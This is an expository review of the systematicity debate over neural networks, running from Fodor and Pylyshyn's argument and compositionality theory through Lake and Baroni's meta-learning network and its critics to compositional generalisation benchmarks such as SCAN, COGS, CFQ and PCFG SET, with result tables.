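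They argue that people who understand a sentence also understand certain related ones, and that a theory of the mind has to explain this because it is no accident. In their view, a system that builds its sentences and thoughts out of reusable parts explains it, but a network does not. They conclude that the mind is not a network at the level of thoughts, even if the brain is a network that carries out the symbolic operations. Critics have objected to every step of this argument.

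### Which abilities come together

Systematicity is the link between the ability to understand or say one sentence and the ability to understand or say others with related structure. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast this with learning a language from an enormous phrase book. A learner can memorise each phrase separately, and so might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have such gaps. Systematicity concerns grammar rather than vocabulary, since a person can know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer".

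A mind without such links would be "punctate", meaning that its abilities would be unrelated to one another. Fodor and Pylyshyn hold that no such minds exist, and they extend the claim from language to reasoning. If people can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store", and can do the same when the sentence lists John and three others, they can also do it when the sentence lists John and two others. Fodor and Pylyshyn were also prepared to bet that most animals are systematic, so that an animal that can learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle can also learn to choose one of a triangle larger than a square.

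Johnson (2004), in *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought*, doubts that even language is systematic. On Johnson's definition, a language is systematic if any two expressions of the same grammatical kind can replace each other in every sentence without making it ungrammatical. English fails this test for nearly every kind of word.

| Words of the same kind | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
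| put, stow | John put his gear down. | John stowed his gear down. |
| show, describe | Alice showed Martha the book. | Alice described Martha the book. |
| each, every | The men each read the book. | The men every read the book. |
| full, fond | The basket is full. | John is fond. |

Johnson considers the obvious reply that "put" and "stow" belong to different, narrower kinds, and answers it with three other verbs. "Boil" allows "the meat boiled" but not "Mary boiled", in the sense that she boiled something. "Eat" allows "Mary ate" but not "the meat ate", and "cook" allows both patterns. Linguists explain this with two overlapping kinds of verb, with "cook" in both. Putting the three verbs in three separate kinds would not explain why "cook" behaves partly like "boil" and partly like "eat". If we instead define a kind as a set of words that behave alike, language is systematic by definition,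 and a theory of the mind has nothing left to explain.

The objection is weaker against Fodor and Pylyshyn's own examples, because Johnson deliberately asks whether a sentence is grammatical, not whether people can understand it. "Alice described Martha the book" is bad English, but any speaker can tell what it means. Johnson gives no example of a person who understands "John loves the girl" but not "The girl loves John". Johnson does show that "related sentences" has no exact meaning until someone says which words are of the same kind. Researchers are still working this out for English, but the designers of an invented language can decide it themselves, which is one reason so many tests of systematicity use one.

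### From the parts to the meaning of the whole

Fodor and Pylyshyn explain the link between abilities in terms of constituents, the words and phrases that make up a sentence. Suppose English has a rule that a noun phrase, a transitive verb and a noun phrase, in that order, form a sentence. If "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases and "loves" is a transitive verb, the rule allows "John loves the girl", "the girl loves John", "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl". A speaker who knows the rule and the words can understand all four sentences.

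Fodor and Pylyshyn add a principle of compositionality to account for meaning, which the rule does not cover. Under this principle, a word makes roughly the same contribution to the meaning of every expression it occurs in. Idioms are exceptions, since knowing what "kick" and "bucket" mean doesn't help someone understand "kick the bucket". But much ordinary reasoning depends on the principle. For example, turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This follows only if "slower than" means the same thing each time.

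The logician Richard Montague gave compositionality a mathematical form around 1970. According to Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, earlier philosophers had mostly kept such mathematics for artificial languages, while Montague saw no important theoretical difference between those and natural ones. On Montague's account, meaning is a structure-preserving map from syntax. Let μ(e) be the meaning of an expression e. For every grammatical rule F that joins expressions, there has to be an operation G that joins their meanings, such that

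μ(F(e₁, …, eₙ)) = G(μ(e₁), …, μ(eₙ)).

In the example, F puts "loves" between two noun phrases. G takes the two people and the relation of loving, and returns the claim that the first person loves the second. The meaning of the whole therefore depends only on the meanings of the parts and on the rule that joined them.

The equation excludes fewer languages than it seems to. A language could be just like English except that "the girl loves John" means that it is raining, and it would still satisfy the equation if G were a list of cases, one of which maps the girl and John, in that order, to rain. To exclude such languages, we must also require G to treat all people alike. Fodor and Pylyshyn impose this requirement by demanding that a word contribute the same thing everywhere.

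The equation also describes only which meaning goes with which sentence, not how a speaker or a machine gets from one to the other. In *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, Duneau (2025) calls a model semantically compositional if its overall behaviour fits such a scheme. A model is syntactically compositional if it breaks down into pieces that match the parts of the sentence, so that we can examine each piece alone. A neural network might behave compositionally even if no one can find such pieces in it.

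### A language of four sentences

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, imagine a group of minds whose language has exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. We can read a as Ann, b as Bill and R as "sees". A mind could master this language by memorising a lookup table with four entries, or by knowing two names, one relation and the rule that any name may stand on either side of R.

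| | Lookup table | Names and a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences understood | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Possible sets of sentences a mind might know | 16 | 4 |
| Sentences gained on learning aRc | 1 | 5 |

No test on the four sentences can distinguish a mind with the full table from one with the rule. But a table can contain any selection of the four entries, which makes 2⁴ = 16 possible minds, including one that understands aRb and not bRa. With the rule, a mind that knows R understands no sentences if it knows neither name, only aRa if it knows just a, only bRb if it knows just b, and all four if it knows both. If every mind we meet understands all four, the rule explains why, but nothing about a table requires it to be complete.

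This is why Goodale and Mascarenhas think systematicity involves more than behaviour. A mind with the table behaves perfectly, and a table may even be the most efficient way to store such a small language. But to explain why no mind ever lacks one of the sentences, we would still need to describe them in terms of a, b and R. We would expect a systematic mind to do well on an NLP test of generalisation, but a good result does not by itself explain systematicity.

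Behaviour can still provide evidence about the mechanism if the test includes something new. Russin and colleagues recount an argument by the philosopher Gareth Evans about a language with a hundred sentences, formed from ten names and ten predicates. A speaker might know a hundred separate facts, or twenty words and a rule. Evans proposed introducing a new name in one sentence and checking whether the speaker understands it in others. In the four-sentence language, we could teach aRc. A speaker with the rule would then also understand bRc, cRa, cRb and cRc, while a speaker with a table would have added only the entry for aRc. Passing this test rules out a plain table, but not a mechanism that extends to only some new names.

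Symbolic systems are not automatically systematic either. Someone could write a rule that allows only a on the left of R and only b on the right, and a mind with this rule would understand aRb but not bRa. Goodale and Mascarenhas concede this, but reply that such a rule is more complex and would need special justification, so symbolic systems are systematic "by default". The explanation then relies on a preference for simple rules as well as on symbols. If a theory of networks could include a similar preference, the two sides would be closer than Fodor and Pylyshyn suggest. *Fodor and Pylyshyn on connectionism* argues more generally that moving from "the classical theory explains this best" to "the classical theory is true" is not a valid inference to the best explanation.

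### What a network can guarantee

In the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss, a unit might stand for the whole thought that John loves the girl. Only the unit's label has parts, so the presence of the unit is no reason to expect another for the thought that the girl loves John. Smaller units such as "John as lover" and "the girl as loved" do not solve this problem, because "John as lover" is no more related to "John as loved" than to any other unit. Like the lookup table, a network of this kind could equally well have contained a different collection of units.

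They do not claim that a network can never behave systematically. Engineers can build a network that carries out a symbolic program, just as they can build a computer out of switches. *Systematicity redux* describes the resulting dilemma for connectionists. If their theory cannot explain systematicity, it is inadequate, and if it explains systematicity by implementing a symbolic system, it is no alternative to the classical theory.

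The best-known reply came from Paul Smolensky, a connectionist who agreed that systematicity needs explaining and that networks do not have it automatically. He proposed giving each name and each role its own vector, a list of numbers. To put a name into a role, the network forms their tensor product by multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other. It then adds together the tensor products for all the names in the sentence. R is the same in all four sentences, so it can be left out. If a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), and the role before R is (1, 0) and the role after R is (0, 1), the four sentences become four patterns over four units.

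| Sentence | a before R | a after R | b before R | b after R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aRa | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| aRb | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| bRa | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| bRb | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

To recover the name before R, the network multiplies the pattern by the vector for that role, which gives back the vector for a or b. With vectors this simple, the columns look like the "John as lover" units that Fodor and Pylyshyn rejected, but the network uses the same vector for a in both roles. A network with the two name vectors, the two role vectors and the multiplication can form all four patterns, so if it can represent aRb, it can also represent bRa.

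Critics asked whether Smolensky's model was a new explanation or a disguised symbolic system. In *On being systematically connectionist*, Niklasson and van Gelder (1994) considered it generally unclear whether this model and others like it met the challenge. Phillips, in *Strong Systematicity within Connectionism*, pointed out that tensors could represent structured objects but that there was no effective way to learn these representations, so the designer had to supply the structure. *Explainability Through Systematicity* is more optimistic about the original challenge.

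This 2025 article distinguishes four senses of "the systematicity of thought" and argues that the supposed conflict with connectionism is not real. It also identifies a "hard" form of the challenge that networks still fail.

### How new a sentence has to be

By the early 1990s, several researchers had trained networks that handled sentences not in their training data. Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, asked how new those sentences were and distinguished three degrees of systematicity.

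| Degree | New sentence | What the training data contained |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Jane saw Tom. | every word in every position it can occupy, but not this combination |
| Quasi | Bob knows that Mary saw Tom. | embedded sentences of this form, and "Tom" as the object of a simple sentence |
| Strong | Tom saw Jane. | "Tom" only as an object, never as a subject |

Hadley argues that people are strongly systematic. For example, a child at the zoo who hears "look at the otter" and asks what an otter is may soon say that this otter is chasing the other one, even though she has never heard the word as the subject of a sentence. In 1994 Hadley extended strong systematicity to include words in new positions inside embedded sentences.

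One of the networks Hadley examined, by Mark St. John and James McClelland, learned to work out who did what to whom. Ten nouns and ten verbs, in active and passive forms, gave 2,000 possible sentences. The network trained on 1,750 of them and got 97% of the other 250 right. Hadley points out that each noun occurs in each position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences. For the training data to lack a noun in some position, all 200 of those sentences would have to be among the 250 test sentences, which is extremely unlikely if the researchers chose the test sentences at random, as they seem to have done. The 97% score is therefore evidence of only weak systematicity. The same reasoning applies to i.i.d. tests in general, since a random split nearly always leaves training examples of a common word in each of its usual positions.

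Hadley's degrees measure behaviour, as do later schemes such as the five tests of compositionality that Dieuwke Hupkes and others proposed in 2020. These schemes do not establish whether a network's architecture explains its success, but they make claims of success easier to compare because they require researchers to state what the training data contained.

### Training on many small languages

The most prominent claim that a network has met the challenge is by Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They used a standard transformer, the type of network behind today's LLMs, with about 1.4 million weights and no built-in symbolic parts. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains the network on a long series of small invented languages so that it learns how to learn a new one. Each round of training, or episode,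 goes like this:

1. A program invents a language. Four words stand for colours, and three function words repeat or rearrange the colours next to them.
2. The program produces up to 14 study examples, which pair a string of words with the right sequence of coloured discs, and up to 10 queries, which are strings without an answer.
3. The network receives a query and all the study examples as a single input, and outputs a sequence of discs.
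4. The training procedure compares this output with the target answer and adjusts the weights.
5. The next episode uses another language, in which the same word may stand for a different colour or function.

The network went through 100,000 such episodes 50 times. Because the meaning of "dax" keeps changing, storing it in the weights doesn't help. A procedure for working out meanings from the study examples and combining them is useful in every episode.

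Lake and Baroni then tested the network on a language they had kept out of training. They froze the weights, so the network could learn the language only from the study examples in its input.

| Word | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| dax, wif, lug | red, green, blue | dax → RED |
| fep | repeats the colour before it three times | dax fep → RED RED RED |
| blicket | puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it | wif blicket dax → GREEN RED GREEN |
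| kiki | swaps what comes before it with what comes after it | dax kiki lug → BLUE RED |

The functions can combine, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" gives BLUE GREEN RED GREEN. A fourth colour word, "zup", appeared only by itself in the study examples, and the network had to use it with the functions. This test resembles Hadley's strong degree relative to the study examples, but it is less new relative to the whole of training, because earlier languages had used the same few words in many different positions.

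Twenty-five people recruited online did the same task, with words and colours assigned at random. They learned the functions in stages and could look at the study examples while they answered.

| | People | Network with meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Exactly right when the answer was longer than any in the study examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that translated each word into one disc | 24.4% | 56.3% |

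The network's figures come from sampling its answers, so it sometimes gave a less probable one. When it always gave its most probable answer, the best training run got every query right. The same kind of transformer, trained in the ordinary way on only the 14 study examples, got no queries right in any of ten runs.

The close match with people is partly a product of the training. To imitate the human results, Lake and Baroni paired 80% of the training queries with the correct answer and 20% with typical human mistakes, so an overall score near 80% is no surprise. The perfect score and the success of a variant they trained only on correct answers are better evidence of systematic behaviour.

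They concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, since a standard network can be as systematic as people if it is trained for that skill. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans and neural networks* provides independent support. Its network with meta-learning handled combinations of colours and animals that were missing from its study examples. Like people, the network also did better when related examples came in blocks than when they were mixed.

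On SCAN, the set of made-up commands, a version of Lake and Baroni's method cut the error rate for a newly introduced verb from 99.27% to 0.22%. On COGS, which asks for the logical form of English sentences, it cut the error rate for familiar words in new uses from 6.08% to 0.87%. But they reported that it got every example wrong when SCAN required longer outputs or COGS required new sentence structures. They think meta-learning can prepare a standard network for queries unlike the study examples, but only when the new episode resembles the training episodes.

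### Strings the network gets wrong

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) explains that a training method would answer the challenge if it reliably produced networks with compositional abilities. A single network with such abilities would not contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn, who never denied that one could exist. The article also reports that the network trained by meta-learning still fails on several examples.

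Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the method more thoroughly in June 2026. They used the most accurate variant of Lake and Baroni's trained network, which had learned only from correct answers. They kept the test language and the study examples, but generated 100 random queries and ran each with every assignment of words to colours. The network got 51 of the queries right under every assignment, 24 under only some and 25 under none.

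This pattern matters more than average accuracy. If the network had learned the rules and made only occasional random errors, it would get nearly every query right most of the time. A query that it gets wrong under every assignment points to a gap in what it learned. The same distinction applies to any model that gets 80% of new combinations right, because occasional errors across all combinations suggest a different problem from consistent failure on a fifth of them.

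Lake and Baroni tested the network on a query that, with English names for the functions, reads "blue surround blue after blue thrice". Blue is the held-out colour, which the study examples show only by itself. The network answered correctly, but the answer is six blue discs, so a network that swapped the two sides of "after", or grouped the words wrongly, would also have got it right. Changing only the first word to "red" reveals such mistakes, because the right answer is then three blue discs followed by red, blue, red.

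The score on this query also depended on which colour Goodale and Mascarenhas held out, although the colours are arbitrary labels.

| Held-out colour | Study examples in fixed order | Study examples shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 56.1% | 59.7% |
| Green | 62.1% | 73.5% |
| Pink | 38.5% | 67.4% |
| Purple | 50.3% | 69.0% |
| Red | 53.8% | 75.8% |
| Yellow | 16.1% | 41.4% |
| All six | 46.1% | 64.5% |

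Lake suggested the shuffling in an exchange with Goodale and Mascarenhas, to check whether the failure came from one unlucky order. Shuffling raised the average by 18 points, so the order was partly responsible. If we also accept answers that group the words in another possible way, the averages rise to 70% and 86%. But the score for yellow remained much lower. The improvement from shuffling also suggests a problem, because the order of the examples doesn't affect what the words mean, and the network had seen examples in shuffled order throughout its training.

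Another experiment changed the function "thrice" so that it repeated a colour a different number of times. In training, function words had always produced between two and eight discs. The network could learn to repeat a colour two to eight times, with accuracy falling as the number rose, but it could not learn to repeat it nine times or once. The limit on length might explain the failure at nine but not the failure at one, because single colour words had produced single discs throughout training. Outside that range, the network failed even when the study examples contained the answer and it only had to copy it.

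Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained new networks on other mixtures of rules. One trained without any functions that output four discs could not reliably learn them, even though its training included functions with shorter and longer outputs. Another, trained equally often on every output length from two to eight discs, struggled to generalise at all.

These results do not all count equally against Lake and Baroni. They had already said that the method does not extend to unfamiliar kinds of episode, and a function that repeats a colour nine times arguably makes an episode unfamiliar. The failures within the original test language are harder to reconcile with their conclusion, because the functions, study examples and vocabulary were the same as in the test the network had passed perfectly, and only the queries differed.

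### Mistakes that people make

A possible reply from Lake and Baroni's article is that people are not perfectly systematic either. Their participants got almost a fifth of the queries wrong, often in predictable ways. If the aim is human-like systematicity, a network may make some errors and still meet it.

Goodale and Mascarenhas answer by distinguishing competence, what someone knows, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. A person who once had an unpleasant encounter with someone named Bill may stumble over a sentence about Bill and still know how such sentences work. But the network they tested, which failed, was the one that had learned only from correct answers, so if any of Lake and Baroni's networks represents competence without human lapses, it is this one.

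Lake and Baroni gave their participants only a handful of complex strings, so we don't know whether people would do better than the network on the new queries. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would have no trouble repeating a colour four times after seeing it repeated three and five times. That seems very likely, but it hasn't been tested. It is less clear that people would get all 25 of the queries that the network always got wrong, since some random strings of function words may confuse anyone. Testing people on the same 100 queries would show whether the network is less systematic than they are or just unsystematic in different cases.

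Such an experiment would still not show whether the method explains systematicity. Lake and Baroni suggest that children may hone the skill through practice, as the network does. On this view, learners acquire the abilities together because they keep meeting tasks that reward using old words in new ways. Goodale and Mascarenhas object that the article does not show how the training guarantees systematic behaviour, or explain such behaviour where it appears. An explanation based on practice would at least predict gaps in combinations unlike those practised, and the failures at one and nine repetitions fit this prediction. But Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why minds with gaps do not occur at all, and practice alone does not rule out such minds.

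LLMs get far more varied practice than Lake and Baroni's network. Russin and colleagues suggest that pretraining on ordinary text is itself a kind of meta-learning, because predicting text constantly requires working out from the context how to continue. Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that GPT-4 scored only 58% on Lake and Baroni's task. But that result is from 2023, and the strongest models have improved so much since that it is poor evidence about what they can do now.

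## Tests that recombine familiar parts

To test for compositional generalisation, researchers leave certain combinations out of the training data but keep all their parts, then test the model on the missing combinations. The tests differ in what counts as a part and in how closely the new combinations resemble the old ones, and changing these has moved scores from nearly 0% to over 90%. Most of the tests use small networks trained from scratch.

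### SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands that each have one correct sequence of actions. The commands use 13 words: five verbs, "left" and "right", and six words that modify or join the rest ("opposite", "around", "twice", "thrice", "and", "after"). The command "jump around left after jump twice" works like this:

1. "After" reverses the order, so "jump twice" comes first and gives JUMP JUMP.
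2. "Around left" means turning left and then acting, four times over, so "jump around left" gives LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP.
3. The full answer is the two sequences joined together, ten actions in all.

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, the usual type for machine translation at the time, to read a command word by word and produce the actions one at a time. They tried 180 versions of the network, with several ways of dividing the commands between training and testing.

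| Split | Training data | Test data | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% of the commands | the other 20% | 99.8% |
| Length | commands that need up to 22 actions | commands that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | "turn left" by itself, and all commands without it | longer commands with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "Jump" | "jump" by itself, and all commands without it | longer commands with "jump" | 1.2% |

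A network can do well on the random split by combining phrases that appeared in training. One network trained on only 4% of the commands got about 93% of the rest right. Even in a 2% sample, every phrase on either side of "and" or "after" in a test command also occurred in the training data, eight times on average. In Hadley's terms, the random split therefore tests weak systematicity, while the "jump" split tests strong systematicity, because the network has to handle the verb in positions where it never appeared in training.

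The "jump" and "turn left" splits are built the same way, yet their scores differ by 89 points. Lake and Baroni think the reason is that the action LTURN occurs in the answers to many training commands, such as "walk left", so the network gets examples of it combined with other actions, while JUMP occurs only as the answer to "jump". They also compared a network's vectors for whole commands using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The nearest command to "run" was "look", at 0.73, but the nearest to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15, so the network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs.

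A single use of "jump" arguably gives a network too little evidence that it works like "walk". Lake and Baroni tested this by adding longer commands with "jump" to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands rose to 38.3% with 8 added commands, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. The network could therefore learn to use the verb, but gradually, whereas a learner with a rule for "twice" should be able to apply it to any verb immediately.

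The errors in the "turn left" split also suggest that the networks had not learned a rule. One typical network made 45 errors, all on commands in which one half was "turn left" or "turn left thrice". It handled "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left". Anyone who understood the longer command would also understand the shorter one, so even a network that scores 90% may not have learned the rule.

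On the length split, networks failed partly because they stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni forced the best network to produce the right number of actions, its score rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, but it still got about two in five commands wrong, even though they contained only familiar words.

Lake and Baroni found a similar weakness in a small English–French translation system. They added the sentence "I am daxy", with an invented French equivalent, to the training data a thousand times. When tested on eight simple variations, such as "you are daxy" and "he is not daxy", the system translated only one correctly. For "tired", which occurred in 80 different constructions, it got all eight right.

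#### What later work made of the scores

Success on SCAN was also ambiguous. Roberto Dessì and Baroni (2019), in *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*, found that a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words in small windows, did far better than the recurrent networks, but concluded that it had not learned systematic rules either. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) held out arrangements such as "jump around right", whose words were all familiar from longer commands. It found considerable generalisation in recurrent networks, but not the all-or-nothing pattern expected from a rule.

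*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) reversed the SCAN task, so that the network had to recover the command from the actions. Models that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on this version, called NACS. One likely reason is that the actions in a SCAN answer, unlike the words of an answer in natural language, depend little on one another, so a simple model can produce them piece by piece.

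### COGS and SLOG

SCAN's "jump" split concerns a single word. Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen's COGS (2020) also tests phrases. The model translates an English sentence into a logical form, which states what exists and who did what. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the logical form is

`*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2, x1) AND eat.theme(x2, x4)`

Each number is a word's position in the sentence, counting from zero, and the asterisk stands for "the". In the eating event (x2), the hedgehog (x1) is the agent, the one who acts, and the cake (x4) is the theme, the thing acted on.

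| Case | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | "hedgehog" only as a subject: "A hedgehog ate the cake." | "hedgehog" as an object: "The baby liked the hedgehog." |
| Structural | nouns with a prepositional phrase only in objects: "Noah ate the cake on the plate." | the same structure in subjects: "The pizza in the oven burned." |

In the lexical case, the model can put "hedgehog" where it has seen hundreds of other nouns, but in the structural case it has never seen a prepositional phrase inside a subject. Small transformers trained on COGS scored close to 100% on many lexical cases and 0% on this structural one. Kim and Linzen concluded that new combinations of structures were harder for both transformers and recurrent networks, and later researchers went further, calling structural generalisation hard for this whole family of models.

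COGS is a narrow basis for that conclusion because it has only three structural cases. In two of them, the right answer requires variable names that never occur in training, so a network of this type can hardly produce it. SLOG, a 2023 extension by Bingzhi Li and others, has many more structural cases. In one, training includes "Benjamin snapped a cookie that Michael served to Olivia", where the cookie is what Michael served, and the test includes "Noah saw the cat that Emma gave a cake to", where the cat is the recipient. Other cases move a phrase into a question, or nest phrases to a depth between those seen in training.

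### CFQ and the measurement of novelty

The designers of SCAN and COGS chose by hand what to leave out of the training data. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) wanted to measure how new the combinations in a test set are. They built CFQ, a set of 239,357 English questions that a model must translate into queries to a public database. The questions range from "What did Commerzbank acquire?" to whether a screenwriter's parent directed, edited and wrote several named films. A program generated the questions from rules and recorded every rule it used.

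The single rules are the atoms, and combinations of rules are the compounds. A good test set, on this view, has nearly the same atoms as the training set, in nearly the same proportions, but very different compounds. To compare two distributions P and Q, Keysers and colleagues use the Chernoff coefficient

C_α(P‖Q) = Σ p_k^α q_k^(1−α),

where p_k and q_k are the shares of item k in the training and test data. The coefficient is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no item in common. The two divergences are

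atom divergence = 1 − C₀.₅(training atoms ‖ test atoms)

compound divergence = 1 − C₀.₁(training compounds ‖ test compounds).

A small example, adapted from theirs, has two verbs ("directed" and "produced") and two question patterns ("Who … Inception?" and "Did Nolan … Goldfinger?"). We treat these four as the atoms and each pairing of a pattern with a verb as a compound, ignoring the names. The training set is "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Nolan produce Goldfinger?". The test set is "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Nolan direct Goldfinger?".

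Every atom makes up a quarter of each set, so C₀.₅ = 4 × √(¼ × ¼) = 1, and the atom divergence is 0. No compound occurs in both sets, so C₀.₁ = 0, and the compound divergence is 1. This is an ideal split by their standard.

Now suppose that the training set has ten questions: four of each of its old compounds and one of each test compound. The atoms are still balanced. Each test compound has a share of 0.1 in training and 0.5 in the test, so

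C₀.₁ = 2 × 0.1^0.1 × 0.5^0.9 ≈ 0.85,

and the compound divergence drops to about 0.15. With an exponent of 0.5 it would have been 0.55. Keysers and colleagues chose the small exponent because it matters more whether a compound occurs in training at all than how often it does.

The real calculation covers many larger combinations and gives less weight to those that nearly always occur inside a bigger one. For their hardest splits, Keysers and colleagues kept the atom divergence at or below 0.02 and made the compound divergence as large as they could, which was about 0.7 on CFQ. On SCAN, a random split had a compound divergence of 0.05, a split by output length 0.44, and their own splits about 0.74. Three types of network failed to generalise compositionally, and accuracy fell steeply as compound divergence rose, so this single number seemed to predict how hard a compositional test would be.

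### Five tests of one model

A single score on any of these datasets combines several abilities. In *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues separated these abilities with five tests on an invented language called PCFG SET, whose words are instructions for editing strings of letters. In "echo remove_first D K , E F", "remove_first" deletes the string before the comma, which leaves E F. "Echo" then repeats the last letter, so the answer is E F F. The researchers matched the length and depth of the expressions to those of real English sentences.

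- **Systematicity** is the ability to combine parts that never occurred together in training. The researchers removed every input with one of four pairs of adjacent instructions, such as "swap repeat", and tested on those inputs.
- **Productivity** is the ability to go beyond the lengths seen in training. Training inputs had up to eight instructions, and test inputs had at least nine.
- **Substitutivity** means that replacing a word with a synonym does not change the answer. The researchers gave four instructions a second name, which was either as common as the first or confined to very short inputs.
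- **Localism** means that the model works out each part by itself before combining it with the rest. The researchers had the model solve the innermost part, put its answer back into the input, and continue outwards. They then compared the result with the model's answer to the whole input.
- **Overgeneralisation** is the use of a rule where the training data make an exception, as when a child says "goed" instead of "went". It is a mistake, but Hupkes and colleagues count it as evidence that the learner has a rule.

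| Test | Recurrent | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out data | 79% | 85% | 92% |
| Systematicity | 53% | 56% | 72% |
| Productivity | 30% | 31% | 50% |
| Substitutivity, equally common synonyms | 80% | 95% | 98% |
| Substitutivity, synonyms only in short inputs | 60% | 58% | 90% |
| Localism | 46% | 59% | 54% |
| Overgeneralisation | 68% | 79% | 88% |

The substitutivity and localism figures measure how often two of the model's answers agree, whether or not they are correct. In the substitutivity test, the answers may agree because the model learned each word separately, rather than because it treats the two as synonyms. When at least one of the transformer's two answers was wrong, they matched in only 34% of cases.

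Hupkes and colleagues designed the language so that a high score on ordinary held-out data would seem to require recombining familiar parts. Yet the transformer lost 20 points when four pairs of instructions were left out of training. The researchers suggest that a model may learn a frequent pair, such as "repeat copy", as one unit. It would then combine units quite systematically, but these would differ from the units the designers intended. The low localism scores fit this explanation, since a model that stores pairs as units need not work out the inner instruction first.

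#### Translation needs context

In PCFG SET, as in arithmetic, the value of a part never depends on its surroundings. In natural language, context can help determine what a word means. A translator of "She hated bananas and she liked dates" can use the word "bananas" to tell that the dates are fruit. *The Paradox of the Compositionality of Natural Language* (Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes, 2021) therefore distinguishes local compositionality, in which the meaning of a phrase depends only on its immediate parts, from global compositionality, in which the rest of the sentence can also matter.

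Dankers and colleagues trained transformers to translate English into Dutch, on up to 69 million sentence pairs, and adapted three of the five tests. Because a sentence can have many good translations, they checked for consistency instead of correctness. For instance, when they joined two sentences with "and", changing a noun in the first often changed the translation of the second. Swapping "doughnut" for "donut" could also change the translation of other words. Models trained on more data were more consistent. The researchers find this awkward because compositionality is supposed to let a learner manage with less data.

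Idioms caused the opposite problem, because the models sometimes translated them too locally, word by word. A translator must treat "kicked the bucket" as a whole when it means "died", but not in "the child kicked the bucket off the pavement". A perfectly local model would translate badly, even though it would pass most tests on artificial data. Dankers and colleagues conclude that the models could process phrases either locally or as a whole, but did not always use the right method. Some of the inconsistencies were errors, and others were normal variation between acceptable translations.

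### The number of constructions in the training data

The gap between lexical and structural cases in COGS may arise because transformers are poor at structure, or because the training data doesn't support the generalisations that the structural cases require. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) argue that the gap arises because COGS has hundreds of nouns but very few kinds of noun phrase.

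They call this type diversity, the number of different constructors, or rules, for building a type of phrase. "A cat" and "the mice" come from one constructor, and "a cat on a mat" comes from another. Replacing "cat" with "dog" in "a cat on a mat" adds no new constructor for noun phrases. In a lexical test, the constructors are single words, so adding verbs increases the type diversity of verbs. In 2022, Patel and others had already found that transformers got nearly everything right on SCAN's "jump" split once the training data had many more verbs.

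#### A rival explanation

Zhengxuan Wu and others suggested in 2023 that the structural case of COGS was hard for a superficial reason. Prepositional phrases occur only in objects during training, so their symbols never come early in the logical form or go with low-numbered variables. When Wu and others added phrases such as "painting the spaceship" in "A man painting the spaceship froze", accuracy rose from 0% to 24.7%.

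Moisio and colleagues repeated this and got 32.0%. When they kept the added phrases in subjects but removed them from objects, accuracy fell to 0.2%. Examples in subjects should have been enough if the order of symbols had been the main obstacle. They argue that the phrases help when they occur in both positions, because the model can then learn that a noun phrase is a single category whose members can replace one another. If the new phrases are only in subjects, nothing connects them to the prepositional phrases already in objects.

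When the added phrases had the same symbol in the logical form as prepositional phrases, accuracy was over 80% wherever they occurred. But "painting" then works just like a new preposition, so the training data in effect show prepositional phrases in subjects, which turns the structural case into a lexical one. Moisio and colleagues avoided this in their own experiments by using a separate symbol.

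#### More kinds of noun phrase

In the main COGS experiment, Moisio and colleagues added one kind of diversity after another to the training data, always keeping prepositional phrases out of the subjects of training sentences. They trained 12 transformers on each version of the data. The table gives the mean score on sentences like "The pizza in the oven burned", with the standard deviation across the 12 runs.

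| Added to the training data | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| only more sentences of the original kinds | Mary saw a cat on a mat. | 1.7% (±1.7) |
| participial phrases in subjects | A dog eating a bone saw … | 6.2% (±4.3) |
| participial phrases in objects | … saw a cat chasing a mouse. | 16.8% (±8.5) |
| adjectives | A big dog eating a bone … | 26.0% (±13.7) |
| relative clauses | … a small mouse that walked. | 55.4% (±18.2) |
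| plurals | Big dogs eating a bone … | 69.3% (±12.7) |
| seven verb tenses | … a small mouse that will walk. | 73.3% (±10.2) |
| two invented constructions | Big dogs a1 a bone … | 92.4% (±1.9) |

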